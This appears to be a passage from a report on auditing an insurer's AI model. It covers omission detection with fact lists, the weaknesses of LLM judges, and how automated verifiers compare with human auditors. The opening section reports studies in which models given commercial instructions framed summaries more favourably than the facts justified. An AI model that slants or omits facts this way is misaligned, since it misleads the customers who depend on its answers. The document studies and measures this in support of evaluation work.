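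The high inclusion rate may not carry over to an insurer's assistant. A model summarising six short facts has little need to leave any out, whereas an assistant searching a large corpus has to leave out almost everything. The facts were also synthetic, as GPT-5.5 drafted them and the researchers reviewed and sometimes rewrote them.

The size of the framing effect is also uncertain, because it depends on the judge. The main judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B, whose labels matched a manual check on 79 of 100 examples (kappa 0.685). When the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B instead to judge summaries from two models, the measured effect rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for one and from 0.234 to 0.315 for the other. The shift was in the same direction with both judges.

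Two human annotators also compared the summaries in each of the 25 pairs with the highest overall distortion and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which instructions had produced which summary. They judged whether either summary created a more favourable impression than the facts justified. They chose the summary written with a goal in 28 of 50 judgments for the high-scoring pairs and in 7 of 50 for the low-scoring ones. The scores therefore track something readers perceive, but a high score doesn't establish that a particular summary misleads.

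When Giannouris and colleagues gave two models a further instruction to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any of them, the framing effect fell by almost two-thirds. However, one of the models put adverse facts earlier than it had under neutral instructions.

The insurer can run the same comparison on its own assistant by asking it real customer questions with and without the commercial instructions. Auditors can then write down what a customer would likely conclude from each answer. If "I should buy this policy" or "my laptop is fully covered" appears only when the commercial instructions are present, the insurer knows which instructions to change.

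## Checking for what the answer left out

A customer tells the insurer's assistant that the airline lost a suitcase full of clothes, and asks how much the policy pays. The assistant replies, "Lost baggage is covered up to €1,200." Statement (A) supports this. The customer isn't thinking about deadlines, so the reply doesn't lead them to a false belief about one. They file 30 days after the flight, nine days after the deadline in (D), and get nothing.

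That answer could pass every check described so far. Claim checking starts from what the assistant wrote, so it misses anything the assistant left out. Writing down the customer's likely conclusion reveals some omissions, such as the missing limit on the laptop, but only when the omission leads the customer to believe something false.

An omission here is information in the documents that the user needed for their question but the answer left out. If the documents never mention an insurance excess, for example, and so the answer doesn't either, the gap is in the documents and their owner has to fix it.

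Omissions seem to be common. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites results from GAMUT, a general benchmark built on consumer images. Omissions made up about two-thirds of the weakest models' failures on GAMUT and over a quarter of the strongest models'. The models that Giannouris and colleagues tested left out almost no facts, but they had only six to summarise.

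### Starting from the question

To find omissions, the auditor has to work in the opposite direction:

1. From the question and the corpus, list the facts that the user needs.
2. Grade how important each fact is.
3. Check whether the answer states each one.

The customer with the €900 laptop asked, "Am I covered?" The assistant answered, "Yes, lost baggage is covered up to €1,200. Claims are decided within 10 working days, and you have a month to file." A list for this question might look like this:

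| Fact the customer needs | Importance | Does the answer state it? |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Lost baggage is covered up to €1,200 | Vital | Yes |
| (B) Electronics are covered up to €300 in total | Vital | No |
| (D) A claim must be filed within 21 days of the flight | Vital | No, it gives a month |
| (E) Baggage returned within 14 days counts as delayed | Useful | No |
| (C) Most claims are decided within 10 working days | Useful | Partly, without "most" |

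The €300 limit now has its own row, so the auditor can't overlook it. Claim checking had already found the wrong deadline, and the insurer should record that fault once, as a contradiction.

Whoever writes the list shouldn't see the answer first, because an answer about limits and decision times draws their attention to those topics. They also need to search the corpus themselves. If the assistant left out (B) because its search never found it, a list made from the same search results will leave it out too.

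The third step is an ordinary entailment check with the texts swapped, so the answer is the premise and the fact from the policy is the claim. The insurer can therefore use its existing verifiers.

### Vital recall

The TREC evaluations have used lists like this since 2003. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes the original definitions. A "nugget" is a fact that an assessor can mark as either present in a response or absent from it. Vital nuggets must appear for the response to be good. The rest, now called "okay", are worthwhile but not essential.

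Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the main score used in 2024:

vital recall = vital facts fully stated in the answer / all vital facts

A partly stated fact counts as zero. The assistant's answer fully states one of three vital facts, so it scores 1/3, or 33 percent. If the insurer also considered (E) vital, the score would be 1/4. Counting all five facts equally would give 1/5. An answer that gave the two limits and the right deadline would score 100 percent without mentioning decision times. Adding the rest of the policy would neither raise nor lower that score.

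In the automatic version, GPT-4o reads passages on the subject, lists up to 30 facts, labels each one vital or okay, and keeps the 20 most important. A second prompt compares the list with each answer. Human assessors needed about an hour per question to edit one of these lists, and two and a half hours to write one from scratch. That is a lot of time to spend on a single conversation, but many customers ask about lost suitcases, and one carefully written list can work for all of them with small changes.

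Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with those of assessors who had edited the lists and matched the answers by hand. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.887 for the overall ranking of systems but averaged only 0.490 for rankings on a single question. The single-question average rose to 0.662 when people edited the lists and the model did only the matching. A fully automatic score may therefore be good enough for choosing between two assistants, but it doesn't reliably show what went wrong in one answer.

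Matching answers to a list can also introduce errors. In 2024, GPT-4o judged 27 percent of the facts on the edited lists to be fully stated, while assessors judged 36 percent to be. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports that GPT-4.1 was more generous than assessors. It gave higher scores to all 20 systems that assessors scored by hand, and the best system's score rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Even by GPT-4.1's count, that system fully stated less than half of the vital facts, though the questions were broad and answers were limited to 400 words.

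### Asking a judge what is missing

Asking an LLM judge to read the documents and the answer and say whether anything important is missing would be much cheaper, but models have been surprisingly bad at much easier versions of this task.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked them to identify the missing parts. An ordinary file-comparison program would do this without mistakes. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 percent, and no model exceeded 40 percent on code.

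When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86 percent on code. The models did worse at finding removed lines when fewer were missing, which suggests that a single missing limit would be hard to catch.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of its input to one another. Attention can act on an inserted line but not on a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7 percent on average, which fits the explanation. An auditor can't use that remedy, because placing the marker requires knowing what is missing. All 14 models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

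A checker in use has a harder job because it has no complete version of the answer to compare against. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges under those conditions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes of the kind that AI "scribes" write from recordings of consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted fault. The fault was a missing fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

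The researchers couldn't use clinicians' published notes as the standard of completeness, because all 98 notes they checked against the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. The two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. The researchers listed the facts from each transcript and corrected the notes to match. An insurer that plans to score its assistant against model answers written by staff should expect to correct some of those answers too.

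Eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices: asking about accuracy alone or also about completeness, requesting a verdict or a score, and asking once or eight times. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note below its clean counterpart, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.50. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

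Those figures overstate how well the judges would do in real use, where there is no error-free version of the same note to compare with. When judging single notes, the two designs that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions, but also 32 percent of the perfect ones.

### Remedies that failed and two that helped

Asking about completeness, changing the answer format and taking more votes each raised paired discrimination by about 0.05 or less on average. None produced a usable detector, which Fox and colleagues define as one that separates faulty notes from clean ones with at most 10 percent false alarms. An automatic search for better prompts also failed because its gains disappeared on new consultations.

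One wording change helped somewhat. A judge already in commercial use had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16 to 26 percent. The judge still flagged 12 percent of clean notes.

Two methods worked better. Both list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one is in the note, rather than asking directly what is missing. The first is a pipeline of model calls. One call lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak entries and grades the rest, and further calls check the note for each fact. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second is a single prompt, found by the automatic search, that tells the judge to list the facts and then check them. It worked only once the researchers gave the judge room to reason.

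| Method | Omissions detected | False alarms | Cost per note | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | Not stated | A score |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |

Detection of omissions graded critical rose to 39.7 percent with the pipeline and 58.9 percent with the single prompt, but both still miss most omissions overall. The insurer might prefer the pipeline for answers that an auditor will repair, because "the €300 limit is missing" is more useful to the auditor than a score of 9 out of 10.

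A list of facts helps a judge detect omissions more when each fact gets a separate verdict. Adding the pipeline's list to an ordinary judge's prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict for each fact, it reached 0.786.

Averaging those verdicts loses much of the gain. Clean notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. In one test with 2.1 percent false alarms, a threshold on the average detected 7.6 percent of omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6 percent from the same verdicts. Vital recall has the same weakness if the list is long, so it is better for comparing assistants than for judging a single answer.

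The benchmark may favour the pipeline, since the researchers built both by listing facts from transcripts. They reply that a simpler method of the same kind, with separately written prompts, did about as well at telling the notes in a pair apart. A physician also sided with the pipeline on all ten sampled notes where its verdict differed from that of the best ordinary judge. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which judge, but was a co-author of the paper.

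### The restated fact

Both methods failed when a note lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Fox and colleagues argue that these omissions matter even though the information was still in the note, because the surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading, and a reader who looked in the expected place would miss it.

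Where a fact appears hardly matters in a short chat reply, but it might in a long conversation. Suppose the assistant mentions the €300 limit in its first reply, and five replies later the customer asks, "So how much will I get for everything?" An answer of "up to €1,200" leaves out the limit when the customer needs it. A checker that searches the whole conversation would find the limit and pass the answer. The insurer should therefore require vital facts about money and deadlines in the reply where they affect a decision, even if that means repeating them.

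There are good reasons not to expect the same detection rates from an insurer's checker. Composo, the company behind the study, sells evaluation tools, and the main results come from one family of judge models. A model from a second family showed the same gap in detection between added and missing content, but one ordinary design detected about 20 percent of omissions with few false alarms.

Clinical notes also differ from chat replies in what they should include. A note should record nearly everything important that came up, so the transcript alone determines what belongs in it. A chat reply should leave out most of the corpus, and what it should include depends on the question.

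The settings didn't carry over even from one set of clinical notes to another. On 261 notes from real products, the pipeline's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7 to 22.4 percent and the single prompt's from 6.2 to 44.2 percent. With its threshold reset on those notes, the single prompt detected 32.2 percent of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent. The insurer will have to set thresholds on its own conversations.

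Anyone checking for omissions will also have to keep checking claims. The pipeline's coverage score was much worse than an ordinary judge at detecting invented content (0.66 against up to 0.94), because adding a false sentence to an answer doesn't remove any facts from the list.

### Judges and clinicians on chatbot answers

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied medical chatbots' answers to patients' questions, which are closer to an insurer's material. They compared the verdicts of three judge models with clinicians' assessments of 540 answers on prenatal care and young adults' mental health. A second set contained 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Clinicians had written the criteria for that set, but GPT-4.1 had applied them.

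The judges rated a random complete answer higher than a random incomplete one 49 to 66 percent of the time. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 percent of all the answers. Worked examples and more detailed grading scales made the judges flag more answers without making them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

Agreement on the verdict often hid disagreement about the reason. When judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in only 24.6 percent of cases, and entirely different ones in 30.2 percent. One patient asked about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. If a program had rewritten the answer to satisfy the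 judge, it would have become longer and still lacked the clinician's warning. (GPT-5 Mini did the comparison of reasons, so these percentages are approximate.)

In a result that DeLucia and colleagues set aside, the judges' success rate on HealthBench rose to between 85 and 93 percent when they received the clinicians' own criteria. The comparison is circular, because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the labels. On the other set, where a model wrote the judges' checklists, the rate was 50 or 51 percent. The two sets differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that models can apply a good list fairly consistently and have trouble writing one. TREC's results suggest the same.

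An insurer has an advantage over these medical judges because its approved documents limit what can belong on the list. The judges had to decide from general knowledge what a patient needed.

### Comparing two readings

An omission that creates a false impression can also be found without a list. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds such omissions in news previews (the headline and picture that people see on social media), which can mislead without containing anything false. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article stresses public concern about aggressive operations that affect ordinary immigrants.

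Their method has a model write down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then from the full article, and compare the two. A preview is misleading if the difference substantially changes how the event appears. The researchers labeled 6,000 previews this way, keeping only those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 agreed, so the test contains few borderline cases.

Smaller open models missed many of the misleading previews. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family detected 42 percent with 5 percent false alarms. A reasoning version detected 71 percent, but with 32 percent false alarms, often because it overstated the importance of harmless differences. After training with the two readings as context, the non-reasoning model detected 88 percent with 16 percent false alarms.

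Li and colleagues also had models repair headlines by adding at most three words. They excluded cases that no new headline could fix, but the exercise shows that completeness needn't take much space. Adding "electronics up to €300" to "Lost baggage is covered up to €1,200" takes four words.

The insurer could have one model write what a customer would expect after reading the reply, and another write what the customer would expect after reading the reply and the whole policy. For the laptop, the two expectations would be €900 and €300. This extends the check on implied conclusions and has the same limit. If the customer would have no expectation about the deadline, the insurer would have nothing to compare, so it still needs the list.

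### Who decides what the customer needed

A good reply about a lost suitcase might have 40 words and the policy 20,000, so the reply has to leave out almost everything. If the assistant includes every condition to satisfy its auditors, customers will miss the €300 limit. Somebody has to decide which facts are important enough to include.

People with different roles make that decision differently. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, collected answers from mental-health chatbots and had three people from different groups label each answer, with a senior expert resolving disagreements. They found omissions in 124 of 3,368 answers. An example is a reply that suggests a user with thoughts of self-harm talk to a friend but gives no crisis line.

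The researchers then measured how well individuals matched the consensus labels for invented content and omissions. Patients had an F1 score of 0.62, members of the public 0.67, and licensed mental-health providers 0.43. The ranking may not be reliable, because the groups had between 9 and 17 members and the researchers had first removed most participants for very low scores. It is still a reason to have customers help write the list, since they can add the rules that surprised them to those that claims handlers know cost people money.

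Written definitions of importance help raters agree. In the study by Fox and colleagues, two models graded the severity of missing details with a kappa of 0.177 without a common rubric. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.662. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the rubric's effect because the second pair were different models and graded a larger set of facts. An outside clinician who used the rubric on 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and was one grade away on the other three.

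Agreement doesn't make the grades right. When the physician on the team reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had called critical, they agreed on one at first and on six after seeing more context. They did consider all ten clinically important. An insurer's rubric could tie the grades to consequences that its staff can look up:

| Grade | Test | Example for the lost laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Without this fact, the customer could lose money or the right to claim | The €300 limit; the 21-day deadline |
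| Useful | Without it, the customer could lose time or have to ask again | Most claims are decided within 10 working days |
| Background | It changes nothing the customer would do | The limit on essentials, once the suitcase is certainly lost |

A fact's grade can change with the conversation. The €300 limit is critical to the customer with the laptop and irrelevant to someone who lost only clothes. If the customer hasn't said what was in the suitcase, the assistant can ask, and the auditor can wait for the next reply before recording an omission. A link to the policy doesn't count as stating the fact. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule, and Moffatt still had to go to the tribunal to get his refund.

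A single percentage can hide the most important omissions. Jiang and colleagues report that Ismail and colleagues tested models on five difficult clinical scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80 to 90 percent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4 to 41.7 percent of the critical ones, such as sending a patient to emergency care. An unweighted checklist would have made these answers look far safer than they were.

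Jiang and colleagues therefore propose that safety-critical omissions should be "non-compensable", meaning that a single one caps the score however complete the rest of the answer is. They would also list prohibited content, which for an insurer might include any promise that it will pay. Nobody has yet tested the complete scheme, but the case for a cap also applies outside medicine. Without a cap, an answer with nine facts out of ten scores 90 percent whether it omits the usual decision time or the €300 limit, even though only omitting the limit costs the customer €600.

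The insurer can apply the cap by failing any answer that lacks a critical fact. This works only if the list of critical facts stays short. For the lost laptop, the list is (A), (B) and (D), and an answer can include all three in one sentence: "Lost baggage is covered up to €1,200, but electronics only up to €300 in total, and you must file within 21 days of your flight."

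## How automated verifiers compare with human auditors

An insurer whose assistant holds thousands of conversations a week can't have people read them all, so automated verifiers will check most of the answers. The insurer needs to know how often a verifier's results would agree with a careful auditor's, and which of the two is usually wrong when they differ.

### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

Thakur and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons, on answers that 45 systems gave to questions on 36 topics. For 22 of the topics, the assessors graded 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage from scratch, and matched GPT-4o on 56 percent of them. The published figures are enough to reconstruct how the two differed on the rest:

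| Share of all pairs | GPT-4o: full support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Assessor: partial support | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Assessor: no support | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o graded 31 percent of the pairs higher than the human assessor did and 13 percent lower. In about half of the cases where it graded higher, it found partial support and the assessor found none.

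Some of the matches would have happened by chance. The assessors chose full, partial and no support for 40.8, 24.5 and 34.7 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4o chose them for 46.1, 35.9 and 18.0 percent. Two raters with these habits who ignored the text would match on

0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 ≈ 0.34

of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33. This is a calculation from the published counts.

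The middle grade causes much of the disagreement. If the insurer treats anything short of full support as a fault, GPT-4o and the assessors agree on 74 percent of the pairs, with a kappa of about 0.47. Assuming the assessors were right, GPT-4o detected 73 percent of the faults by this standard, with a false-alarm rate of 26 percent.

### Who was right when they disagreed

To test that assumption, Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled up to 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. For the topics that the assessors had graded without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the assessor 31 percent. In the other 18 percent, the person agreed with neither.

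For these disagreements, kappa was 0.29 between the referee and GPT-4o and −0.03 between the referee and the assessors. Low values were inevitable because the sample contained only pairs that GPT-4o and the assessor had graded differently, so the referee could agree with at most one of them on each pair. These figures therefore don't measure how reliable the assessors were on ordinary pairs.

Assuming the referee would have accepted every grade on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, GPT-4o would have been right on roughly 78 percent of the pairs and the assessors on roughly 70 percent. Nobody tested that assumption, and GPT-4o and the assessor could have agreed on a wrong grade.

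There was also only one referee, who graded leniently. On the disputed pairs, the referee found full support half the time, while the assessors' most common grade was "no support" and GPT-4o's was "partial support". A stricter referee might have sided with the assessors. Llama 3.1 405B judged the same pairs and agreed with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60) much more than the referee did. That could mean GPT-4o was right, or only that language models tend to grade alike.

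Thakur and colleagues also read some of the disputed pairs to see what had gone wrong. GPT-4o sometimes treated similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as the same. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, and it gave "partial support" to sentences that shared only a theme with the passage.

The assessors' mistakes came mostly from careless reading. One answer stated that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked the claim unsupported. Another assessor found full support for a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles in a passage that, as quoted, never mentions Styles. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew, which is also a common fault in verifiers.

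### Seeing the verifier's grade first

For the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own. Exact agreement over these 4,165 pairs rose to 72 percent, and kappa, calculated the same way, rose to about 0.57.

The rise is consistent with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. An auditor who sees "supported" beside "Claims are decided within 10 working days" may look up (C), recognise the number and move on without noticing that the claim leaves out "most". Auditors also need a reason to reject the suggestion but not to accept it. The changes in grades fit this account. Cases where GPT-4o found partial support and the assessor found none fell from 15.1 to about 8.5 percent, but cases where GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.3 percent. Assessors apparently deferred to GPT-4o on borderline pairs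 but still overruled it when its grade looked plainly wrong.

This wasn't a clean test, though, because the two conditions used different topics, and the second set may have been easier. The suggested grades may also have helped assessors find evidence they had overlooked. An insurer could separate these effects by showing auditors the verifier's verdict for a random half of the same claims and deliberately making some of those verdicts wrong. If auditors accept the wrong verdicts more often than they make the same mistakes unaided, they are anchoring on the verifier's verdicts.

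Showing auditors the verifier's verdict may still save time when they repair answers. But the insurer can't validate the verifier with labels from auditors who saw its verdicts.

### The 2025 evaluations

The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* compares grades from its automated judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, with those of NIST's assessors on 17 narratives, which are questions written as descriptions of several sentences. The model and the assessors ranked the systems similarly, but their scores for single narratives agreed much less closely.

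GPT-OSS 120B also scored almost every system higher than the assessors did, by very different amounts. The assessors gave two systems 0.54 and 0.48 for how well their sentences were supported. GPT-OSS gave the same systems 0.60 and 0.79, which reversed their order.

Another TREC track of the same year, RAGTIME, had systems write English reports from news articles. Most of the reports drew on articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) count a sentence as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it alone. They compared human verdicts with those of an automatic judge built on Llama 3 70B. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of systems was 0.66, but scores on single topics correlated at only 0.44. For the system with the highest human score on multilingual reports, humans judged 64 percent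 of sentences supported, while the automatic judge counted 93 percent.

The human scores include 7,961 verdicts from GPT-5 Mini, because an error in assigning the work meant that the assessors judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs. On 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 81 percent. The combined scores correlated almost perfectly with scores that counted every missing human verdict as "not supported", which suggests that GPT-5 Mini rejected most of these pairs. Some of the strictness that Lawrie and colleagues attribute to the assessors may therefore have come from the model.

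Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The automatic scores, some above 95 percent, fit that conclusion much better than the mostly human scores do.

### Ranking assistants and judging single claims

In all three evaluations, the automatic judge ranked systems better than it judged single items. In 2024, Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the assessors' ranking was above 0.79, even though they disagreed on 44 percent of the pairs graded from scratch.

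A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a verifier detects 75 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of supported ones. It checks 1,000 claims from each of two assistants. Assistant A made 100 unsupported claims and assistant B made 200.

| | Real faults flagged | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 75 | 90 | 165 |
| Assistant B | 150 | 80 | 230 |

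The verifier correctly ranks A above B, yet more than half of its flags on A's claims are false alarms. Consistent harshness or leniency hardly affects a ranking because it shifts every system's score in the same direction. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary judge whose scores are consistently 0.3 points lower than people's. Its scores correlate with theirs at 0.95, but the kappa is only 0.45.

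The ranking can be wrong when the verifier's error rates differ between the assistants. If A paraphrases more freely than B and the verifier tends to flag paraphrases, its false-alarm rate on A's claims might be 20 percent. It would then flag 75 unsupported claims and 180 supported ones from A, 255 in total, and the better assistant would look worse. An insurer that compares two versions of its assistant should therefore have auditors check some claims from both.

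### Errors in the benchmark labels

Published comparisons of verifiers also depend on human labels, some of which are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such errors in 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, 11 of which belong to LLM-AggreFact. Four language models first judged every item and explained their verdicts. For the 40 percent of items on which at least one model disagreed with the label, another model checked whether the explanation was complete, coherent and faithful. Two of the researchers then read each of the 344 remaining items together with the model's explanation.

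Two readers checked 344 of the 1,749 items. They found that 117 (6.7 percent of all items) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1 percent) were ambiguous. In the other 68, the model was wrong. The readers' first answers agreed on only 52.4 percent of the 344 items, so they went back over many of them. Each item took about four minutes.

The most common type of ambiguity was incomplete information in the document, such as only part of a person's name. Other items depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. A few depended on how much rounding to allow.

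Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of nine verifiers. These were the top five on the original labels:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 before (rank) | Macro-F1 after (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
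| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |

MiniCheck narrowly led o1 in the original ranking but fell 4.2 points behind it after the labels were rechecked. An insurer that had chosen its verifier from the original ranking would have been misled by labeling errors.

The corrected ranking has its own bias, however. Seo and colleagues inspected a label only if at least one of the four models had disagreed with it, so they couldn't find errors that all four models shared with the original annotators. If an annotator and all four models passed a claim because it was true, even though the document didn't support it, the item would keep its wrong label, and a verifier that correctly rejected the claim would lose points. The 6.7 percent is thus a minimum for these 1,749 items. It also doesn't carry over to the full benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues had already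 filtered out many unclear statements and balanced the labels.

Each correction also moved a label towards a verdict that a language model had given. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. The readers saw the model's explanation before deciding, which may have anchored their judgements. Still, the corrections fit what happened at TREC. Most changed "unsupported" to "supported", as expected if the original annotators had overlooked evidence.

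The same selection probably explains why o1 scored lower than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the ambiguous items, with a macro-F1 of 9.4 against 13.5. An item entered this set only after a capable model's verdict had differed from its label, so other capable models' verdicts were likely to differ from the label too. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that the benchmarks treat ambiguity in different ways.

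### Hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between verifiers to build *FaithBench*, a deliberately difficult test. They started with summaries by ten language models and kept passages for which five popular verifiers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing unsuitable passages, they had 750 summaries of 75 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, marked the errors in the summaries.

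The best verifier, RAGAS, had a balanced accuracy of 62 percent, where guessing gives 50. RAGAS splits a summary into claims, and here it used GPT-4o to judge them. When GPT-4o judged whole summaries, its balanced accuracy was 52 or 56 percent, depending on the prompt. For most verifiers, the majority of errors were serious faults they missed.

These percentages don't describe ordinary use. When five verifiers disagree about a summary, some must be wrong, and several of the verifiers Bao and colleagues tested had also helped to choose the summaries. An insurer can expect better results on a random sample of its own answers. FaithBench does show that a verifier can have a good average and still do little better than guessing on the cases where an auditor would most like help.

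Human annotators also found these cases hard. When they worked alone in the first round, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) could be as low as 0. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.75 for distinguishing clearly sound summaries from clearly faulty ones, and 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable ones. These higher figures measure agreement after discussion, so a new pair of annotators might not reach the same verdicts.

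FaithBench's scoring also differs from what an insurer needs. Bao and colleagues label an addition "benign" when the passage doesn't support it but common knowledge or reasoning does, and they count benign additions as acceptable when scoring verifiers. An assistant that adds a true sentence about the Montreal Convention would pass, although none of the insurer's documents mentions it. Before using FaithBench to choose a verifier, the insurer would have to count benign additions as faults.

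### How well people agree with one another

A kappa of 0.33 between a verifier and an auditor would be poor if two auditors reached 0.80 with each other, but reasonable if they reached 0.35. Thakur and colleagues had a second person judge only the disputed pairs, so their study doesn't show how often two assessors would agree on ordinary pairs.

Han and colleagues compared language models with human annotators on a related task. Three annotators scored each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, as wrong, partly right or right. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.80. Of the 54 language models that did the same task, the best had an average kappa of 0.81 with the annotators, GPT-4o had 0.73 and the chat version of GPT-5 had 0.72.

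A score of 0.80 isn't a suitable baseline for an insurer, because comparing an answer with a short reference is easier than finding support for it in a policy. The annotators had also scored at least 80 percent accuracy on a trial of 350 tasks and attended weekly review sessions. When judging support, Rashkin and colleagues' trained annotators agreed less with the experts than with one another.

Four of the models agreed with the annotators noticeably more than the annotators agreed with one another. Han and colleagues leave open whether such models are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people disagree about. The first explanation is quite possible. Suppose each of three auditors is right about 90 percent of claims and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of claims, while a verifier that is always right will agree with each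 of them on 90 percent. Agreement between people is a useful reference point, but a verifier can exceed it.

A verifier's performance on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. When researchers compared LLM judges with clinicians or other experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks. This variation is a good reason for the insurer to test its verifier on insurance answers, even if the same model does well on medical ones.

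### Whether verifiers can replace auditors

Thakur and colleagues suggest that language models can be a reliable alternative to people for judging whether a passage supports a claim. Their referee sided with GPT-4o more often than with the human assessors, who had sometimes missed a fact in the middle of a passage. An automated verifier also doesn't get tired and can check every answer. Lawrie and colleagues note that having people assess long reports would cost too much, so without an automated check, those reports would often go unchecked.

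The case against replacing human auditors with automated verifiers is strongest for individual verdicts. GPT-4o graded more leniently than the human assessors, and a missed fault harms a customer more than a false alarm harms the insurer. In a test by Do Rosario and Atef, the newer GPT-6 Astra still passed some unsupported claims and raised many false alarms. Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels in LLM-AggreFact, the source of the claims, but only people can find out how many.

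Using one model to check another can also be circular, because two versions of the same model may have learned the same false expectations. An assistant that has read many insurance policies may write "you have a month to file" because a month is common, and a related verifier may pass the claim for the same reason. Li and colleagues list such shared failures among the risks of automatic judges in healthcare, along with a preference for the output of related models. Few of the 134 studies they reviewed took precautions, and only eight used calibration, which includes tests for such preferences.

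One reply is that the verifier's task is easier. The assistant has to search, select and write, whereas the verifier only has to compare a given claim with a given passage. A model that wrote "a month" by default may well detect the conflict when it is given (D). This is plausible for plain contradictions, but less so when the passages don't mention the point and the claim happens to be true.

Another option is to use a verifier from a different company. This should reduce the favouritism that Jacovi and colleagues measured, but Pavlíček and colleagues found that it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

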